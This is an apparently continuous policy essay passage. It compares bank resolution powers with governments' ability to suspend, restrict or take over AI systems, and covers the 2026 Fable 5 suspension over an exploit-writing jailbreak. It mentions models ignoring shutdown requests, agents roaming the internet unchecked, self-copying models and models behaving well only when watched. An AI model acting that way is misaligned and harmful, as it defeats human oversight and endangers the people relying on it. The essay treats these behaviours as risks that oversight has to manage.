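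Accounting rules let SVB leave those losses out of its reported capital, so it still counted as well capitalised and the capital thresholds never forced regulators to act. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it needed to raise money to cover losses, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. On Friday California's regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

Over the weekend officials had to decide whether to let the uninsured depositors lose money, as they normally would. Depositors at other banks were asking whether their bank would be next, and prominent investors were publicly calling for a rescue. On Sunday officials protected every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, by invoking the systemic risk exception. This exception lets the FDIC ignore the least-cost rule when a failure threatens the whole financial system, and it needs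 approval from the same three authorities as orderly liquidation.

The Federal Reserve announced on the same day that it would lend to other banks for up to a year, accepting their bonds as security at face value instead of their lower market price. SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion. The law requires other banks to repay what the exception costs the fund, so taxpayers did not bear that loss directly.

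Regulators used much of the resolution playbook for SVB, although Zhang argues that they threw it out. The FDIC took control, removed SVB's senior managers and ran the business through a bridge bank. About two weeks later it agreed to sell much of the business to First Citizens. SVB's first living will, filed in December 2022, had included a sale of the whole bank as an option. Regulators did abandon the part of the playbook that would have imposed losses on uninsured depositors.

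Zhang also suggests that the FDIC could have used orderly liquidation. That authority excludes insured banks, as the same article notes, so it could have applied only to SVB's parent company, not to the bank that held the frightened depositors' money.

SVB is therefore good evidence that regulators can take control of a fairly large bank within days, even in a panic, and that they will protect creditors whom the law does not require them to protect. Protecting those creditors preserves the implicit guarantee.

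### Credit Suisse

After years of scandals and losses, Credit Suisse, a G-SIB, suffered a run in the same month. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had a plan much like the American one. FINMA would take over the parent company, make bondholders absorb losses and keep the subsidiaries running. A year earlier, FINMA had described the bank's emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement".

On 19 March the Swiss authorities announced instead that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would buy Credit Suisse. UBS was reluctant and got most of what it wanted. According to Zhang, the central bank supplied $108 billion of emergency funding and the government agreed to cover about $10 billion of losses. The authorities also cancelled $17 billion of Credit Suisse bonds, while its shareholders, who would normally lose everything before bondholders do, received something for their shares.

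The government used emergency rules to complete the sale without a shareholder vote, and officials threatened to remove Credit Suisse's directors when they objected to the terms. These actions show that the state had power over the bank, but officials worried about the consequences of using the prepared plan.

The Financial Stability Board's review, which Zhang cites, found that the authorities could have carried out the plan. They preferred a merger because it offered immediate certainty. They feared that losses for bondholders would spread to other institutions, that customers would not trust a rescued Credit Suisse standing alone, and that converting debt into shares might go wrong. The merger created a single bank with a balance sheet about twice Switzerland's annual output.

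### Zhang's argument against the resolution plans

Zhang draws two conclusions from these cases. The first is that living wills and orderly liquidation deal with one firm at a time, so they will not stop a panic that affects many. In 1933, 2008 and 2023, Zhang argues, the government restored confidence only with measures that covered the whole system, such as deposit insurance and emergency lending open to many firms.

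The second conclusion is that officials will be too frightened to use an untested method even when only one firm is in trouble, because they cannot tell at the start of a run whether the problem will spread. SVB's combination of uninsured deposits and bond losses was unusual, for example, but every bank's bonds had lost value.

An invented calculation shows why caution favours a rescue. Suppose a rescue costs $20 billion. Resolution costs $5 billion if it works and $300 billion if it sets off runs elsewhere. If p is the probability that it sets off runs, its expected cost is:

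**5 × (1 − p) + 300 × p = 5 + 295p**

Resolution is cheaper than the rescue only if p is below 15 ÷ 295, or about 5 percent. Officials would have to be about 95 percent sure that a method nobody had tried on such a firm would work. If they also counted $30 billion of future damage from moral hazard against the rescue, the limit would rise to about 15 percent. But that damage would come years later, perhaps under another government, so officials are likely to give it less weight than an immediate collapse.

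SVB and Credit Suisse support different parts of the argument. By Sunday the run on SVB had become a wider panic, so a plan for one bank would not have been enough. Zhang regards Credit Suisse's trouble as confined to that bank. If he is right, the prepared method suited it, and officials still refused to use it. The Swiss decision is hard to dismiss as evidence, though two cases from one month can't establish what regulators will always do.

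Continental Illinois is a less convincing example. Zhang presents its rescue as a successful action aimed at one firm and a forerunner of orderly liquidation, but the FDIC protected all of the bank's creditors, which orderly liquidation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Zhang proposes that regulators practise the new methods on firms whose failure would be serious but not catastrophic, which Congress could allow by lowering the $250 billion threshold to perhaps $25 billion. The Federal Reserve's experience offers some support for this idea. The Fed took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes in the 2008 crisis, but only two months to set up thirteen in 2020, when it could copy its earlier designs.

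### What can be said for living wills

The best defence of living wills, the plans banks write for their own bankruptcy, is that they are useful even if they don't replace rescues. Suska argues that they give regulators better data, make it clearer who is responsible for what, and push executives to think about how complicated their bank has become. A bank that simplifies its structure while it is healthy is easier to take over later, even if officials ignore the plan. Suska concedes that nobody can write a plan for a $2 trillion bank that officials could simply follow in a crisis. Regulators had rejected most of the early plans as unrealistic or inadequate.

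Zhang doubts that these benefits are large. A bank's first few plans take a lot of work, but updating the tenth takes little, so the pressure to simplify fades. Banks have also seen regulators set the plans aside. Neither side has measured how much simpler or safer the plans have made banks, so this part of the dispute is still a matter of judgement.

In defence of orderly liquidation, Berndt and colleagues found that large American banks' borrowing costs had risen, which suggests that lenders take the threat of losses somewhat more seriously than they did before 2008. The Swiss plan also had some value, because it gave officials a fallback if the merger talks failed. Judging by the terms UBS obtained, though, it did not give them much bargaining power.

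### Loosening the requirements in 2026

After the 2023 failures, the FDIC expanded its rule on resolution plans for insured banks. It is now trying to cut that rule back sharply, according to Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026). National Mortgage News reports that the proposal, dated 25 June 2026, would raise the asset threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion and exempt 16 of the 48 banks now covered.

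More than half of the required content would also be deleted. According to KPMG, the deletions include the public part of each plan, the FDIC's judgment on whether the plan is credible, and a report on the bank's key depositors.

Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* that Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, wants quick access to critical operating data instead of long narratives written by the banks. The experience of 2023 gives him a reasonable case. Officials with one weekend to find a buyer need to know which computer systems and employees the bank can't run without, and a narrative about a hypothetical failure is little help. Under his proposal, SVB would still have had to file, since its assets had passed $100 billion in 2021. But a report on key depositors would have shown how few customers could start a run at a bank like SVB, and the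 FDIC would need to get that information another way.

Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, would go further. He wants large banks to file living wills every five or ten years instead of every two or three, according to *US regulators should ease banks' 'living will' requirements, OCC's Gould says* (Roland, 2026). A plan can go out of date much faster than that. SVB roughly tripled in size in the two years to the end of 2021, so a five-year-old plan would have described a very different bank.

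Gould also abstained in May when regulators voted to publish their latest reviews of the Dodd-Frank plans, because he saw problems with the process, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026). The reviews covered the eight largest American groups and 56 foreign ones, and found no shortcomings (FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026)). That result is only modestly reassuring, since Credit Suisse's plan had also passed review.

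The June proposal would not change the FDIC's power to take over a bank. It also would not bring regulators closer to getting the practice that Zhang recommends, which has to come from real failures. In *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, a November 2025 summary of the argument, Zhang noted that regulators still had not used orderly liquidation fifteen years after Congress created it.

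### Comparing the law with the record

A fair comparison of banks and AI systems looks at what the law allows governments to do about each, and separately at what governments have done. People often compare everything that banking statutes allow with the little that governments have so far done about AI, which makes banks look fully under control and exaggerates the gap.

How regulators have treated failing banks depends heavily on the bank's size. Zhang counts 373 failures since 2010 among banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and none of them received special treatment. At SVB, regulators took control but would not let depositors lose money. At Credit Suisse, a larger bank, officials chose a subsidised merger instead of using the plan they had finished. Regulators have been least willing to use their full powers on the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and those banks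 most closely resemble an entrenched AI system.

The third difference is therefore real but smaller than the statutes suggest. The law lets regulators take over a very large bank and specifies in advance who would then run it. But whether they would use that power on one of the largest banks depends on how much damage they expect and how far they trust a method they have never tried at that scale.

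## What governments can do to an AI system

In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide within hours. This is the best evidence against a claim often made by people who compare banks with AI systems, that a government can take control of a bank but has no such hold over an AI system.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

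The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person lived. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order allowed American users to keep their access, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the practical effect a global kill switch.

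The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

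In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that the standard used against Fable 5 would stop almost all new releases if applied to every company. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so others can check it.

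Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had a fallback. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that switching might still take work. Companies had to find every program that called the suspended models, including any set to adopt the newest model automatically. Some also had to check whether their own rules or promises to customers allowed a substitute.

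On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the restored model worse than the original.

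Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

### Why Fable 5 was easy to switch off

Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but a model can reach many people before any of them depend on it. No insurer had laid off its claims staff because of Fable 5, and most users could return to the model they had used the week before.

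The Fable 5 shutdown doesn't show that a government could stop an entrenched system as easily. The same government needed seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon, where staff had built software and working habits around it. Nobody had had time to build these around Fable 5.

Even so, officials faced pressure to end the suspension quickly. Rozenshtein thought a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Officials who switched off a model that processes a country's insurance claims would face much stronger pressure from the first day.

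The case is still evidence that governments have some power over AI systems. A government can have a model switched off worldwide in an evening if it has authority over the model's provider, the provider is willing to obey, and the model runs only on computers that the provider controls or rents.

### How solid the American power is

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

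The letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

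The department could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). But the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That argument would better support blocking those answers than banning all foreign access.

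An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later. Anthropic had complied without waiting for a court to decide whether the order was lawful. A provider that refused might have kept its model running while the case went on. By contrast, when the FDIC becomes a bank's receiver, it immediately gains the bank's powers by statute.

The order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A provider that could verify nationality would have cut off only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider such checks, so the same order might not cause a worldwide shutdown next time. Export controls are therefore a poor tool for removing a misaligned model from American insurers whose staff are all American.

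### The powers in force

The European Union has the clearest legal power to stop a general-purpose model. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This is formally a request, but under Article 101 a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has only been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how quickly it would act.

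European data protection authorities can ban a company from processing personal data, and Italy's authority used that power against ChatGPT in 2023. The ban depended on privacy law, so the same power might not stop a misaligned model that handled personal data lawfully.

American states mainly require AI developers to disclose information. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't let officials order a shutdown. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027.

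At the US federal level, much depends on companies' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation on the release of advanced models. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

Financial regulators also have power over the technology suppliers that banks and insurers depend on. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, European authorities name critical suppliers and can inspect them. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend their use of a supplier's service if the supplier doesn't deal with a serious risk. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

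The same law requires financial firms to have tested plans for leaving a supplier that supports their critical work. A European insurer that uses an outside company's AI model to process claims may already need the kind of fallback described earlier. Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury names critical suppliers and regulators can then give them directions or restrict the services they provide to financial firms. Both regimes apply to AI only where the financial sector uses it, so they would not help if hospitals or power companies could not do without a model.

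### Britain's proposed shutdown power

British legislators have tried to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let the government shut down AI systems directly. A clause drafted by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an emergency shutdown power in the House of Lords.

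The government rejected the idea that month. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). This is a good objection to relying on a national shutdown power for every AI danger, but a weaker objection to having one at all. If a faulty model were running British power stations, switching it off in Britain would protect them, whatever happened abroad.

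On 19 October the UK government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), who criticises the amendment in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would let ministers inspect foreign AI developers, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power and thinks it too weak, because it lets the government gather information only after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control". Neither Smith nor Miller describes a power to shut down a model.

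### Bank powers and their nearest AI equivalents

The table sets the bank powers beside the closest ones over AI.

| Power over a bank | Nearest power over AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | US export licence, used for two models in June 2026 | A general licence to release or run a model |
| Inspection | The European Commission can demand information and evaluate models. Financial regulators can inspect critical suppliers. | A similar federal power in the US, where testing is mostly voluntary |
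| Order to stop a practice | The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it for refusing | A matching American or British power |
| Removal of managers | None designed for AI | Less than it seems, since new managers would inherit the same model |
| Action on falling capital | None | An agreed measure of danger that forces officials to act |
| Living will | Financial firms' plans for leaving critical suppliers | A plan covering all of a model's users |
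| Closure | EU withdrawal or recall, data protection bans, US export controls | A reliable way to reach copies the provider doesn't control |
| Receivership and bridge bank | A bankruptcy trustee, if the provider is insolvent | A way to take over a dangerous model while its provider is solvent |
| Conversion of debt into capital | None | Little, unless the provider is running out of money |

Governments have more power to stop an AI system than the usual comparison with banks suggests, particularly in the EU. They have much less power to keep one running under different control.

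The lack of an agreed measure of danger also caused trouble in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the same jailbreak was. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale. The draft scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Regulators might one day require action at certain scores, as they do at certain capital ratios. But the scale would measure how outsiders could misuse a model, so a model that pursued its own aims without anyone jailbreaking it could score zero.

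### Keeping a model working under new control

When the FDIC takes over a bank, customers keep their services while someone new makes the decisions. No government has a ready legal process for doing this to an AI model. A government can order the provider to change or withdraw the model, but the provider has to carry out the order.

In some ways an AI provider would be no harder to take over than a bank. If a statute put an official in charge, the engineers could keep working and the computers would run as before. The official could collect payments from customers and sign contracts with electricity suppliers. This might be enough if the provider were insolvent but its model were sound.

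A takeover would not change a misaligned model's aims, but the official could restrict the model while its users prepared to leave. In the earlier insurance example, people could approve every large payment, engineers could cut the model's internet connection, and insurers could stop giving it new tasks. Suppose the model has a 1 percent chance each month of causing $500 billion of harm, and these restrictions reduce that chance to 0.2 percent. As before, an immediate shutdown costs $40 billion. A shutdown with a fallback costs $13 billion, including the fallback itself, which takes seven months to prepare.

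| Choice | Cost of shutdown | Expected harm before shutdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off today | $40 billion | None | $40 billion |
| Run normally for seven months, then switch off | $13 billion | $34 billion | $47 billion |
| Run with restrictions for seven months, then switch off | $13 billion | $7 billion | $20 billion |

With these invented figures, the restricted phase-out is by far the best choice. This result depends on whether restrictions reduce the danger by four-fifths, which would be hard to establish for a model that might behave well when watched. If they reduced it only to 0.9 percent a month, the total would be about $44 billion, and an immediate shutdown would be better.

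A government might get these restrictions without a takeover. The Commission can already ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, and the new classifier on Fable 5 shows that a provider under pressure can restrict a model and return it to service within weeks. But Fable 5 was off for most of that time, and the classifier dealt with only one known technique. Officials would need to take over the model if the provider refused to act, ran out of money, or had relied so much on the suspect model for its own work that nobody could trust the provider's reports.

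### Copies outside the provider's control

Governments use all these powers mainly by giving orders to companies. That works well for a bank, since one company holds the licence and a court can decide who owns its loans. But anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run the model, even if a court has ruled that they may not.

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it had not published the weights. If the insurers used an open-weight model, officials could order its developer to remove the official download, but this would not affect the copies already on the insurers' computers. Officials would have to find each insurer and order it to stop using the model. That is feasible for ten licensed insurers but much harder for thousands of small firms and private users.

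In 2024 California legislators passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, but the governor vetoed it. The requirement would have covered only models and modified versions that the developer still controlled. The drafters also recognized that critical infrastructure might depend on these models, so developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt it.

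Foreign providers and hosts also limit what a government can do. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was one of those that reproduced the Fable 5 exploit in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were right, the Commerce Department had removed one source of the exploit but could not give the same order to a Chinese company serving Kimi K2.7 from China. Britain is in a weaker position because it has no leading developer of general-purpose models and, as Smith notes, depends on American and Chinese ones. Although British officials could block Fable 5 in Britain, American officials could switch it off there without asking them.

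How much the remaining copies matter depends on the danger. If officials want to stop a faulty model from misreading insurance claims, removing 95 percent of its copies prevents most of the harm. But if the model can copy itself and break into other computers, the remaining 5 percent might be enough for it to spread again.

A shutdown order also assumes that the system stops when its provider complies. This is usually true of a model that runs only on its provider's servers. Some models have ignored shutdown requests in tests, but an engineer can still turn off the servers. The assumption fails if the model has put copies elsewhere. A government also can't order a provider to stop activity that neither of them has noticed. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages.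 It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

### Proposals and the gaps they would close

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in July 2026, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. The bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order frontier AI companies to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. It would give American officials a firmer basis for acting than export law and would cover American users. But it would not affect copies outside those companies' control or keep essential work going after a shutdown. A shutdown mechanism also needs protection from impostors, because an attacker who could switch off a widely used model would do serious damage. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, some models stopped for fake requests.

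Another proposal is a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that most American stockbroking firms must join. It writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them, under the supervision of a federal regulator. An AI version could hire specialists more easily than a government department could. It could agree on a measure of danger, make members practise shutdowns, and set standards for protecting weights from theft so that fewer copies escaped. But it could not recall a copy that had escaped, and expelling a provider would not keep its model working for the people who needed it. There is also an obvious risk that the largest providers would write rules to suit themselves.

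Governments could impose duties on AI providers that grow with a system's importance, as capital requirements do for global systemically important banks. A provider whose model did a large share of a country's claims processing might have to support common formats, help customers maintain a fallback, or stop taking new customers until existing customers had a fallback. These duties would not give governments the power to take over the model, but they would make that power less necessary, because officials could switch the model off with less disruption.

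Such duties would need a measure of dependence, which existing rules lack. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A new model can pass that threshold before anyone depends on it, while an older, smaller one that every insurer uses may fall below it. The Commission can also consider a model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU, but Fable 5 shows how far reach and dependence can differ. Regulators would also have to count users across all copies of a model. If fifty hosting companies each served two of a country's hundred insurers with the same open-weight model, no host would look important, though every insurer would depend on that model.

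Governments would have to place duties on the companies that run copies of a model to reach those outside the provider's control. Sobel's clause did this by covering data centres, which are easier to find than files. A large model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so a government could stop many of the copies on its own territory this way. It would miss small models that run on office computers and anything hosted abroad. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for international agreement on principles that include being able to "step in" when AI goes wrong, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. An agreement would reach more of these copies than any national law, but only if the countries with the data centres enforced it.

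Public takeover of failed technology firms is the proposal closest to bank receivership. Britain already has a similar law for energy companies. When the supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court appointed an administrator, who used government funding to keep supplying its customers until a rival bought the business. An equivalent law for AI providers could keep a sound model running after its provider went bankrupt.

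For a misaligned model, the law would have to allow a takeover on grounds of danger, since the provider might be highly profitable. The administrator would also need engineers who could restrict the model and check their work without its help. Even then, the state might use a takeover to avoid a shutdown and pay to keep a dangerous system running. The law could guard against this by ending the administrator's authority to run the model after, say, 90 days unless a minister signed an extension, which the minister would then have to defend.
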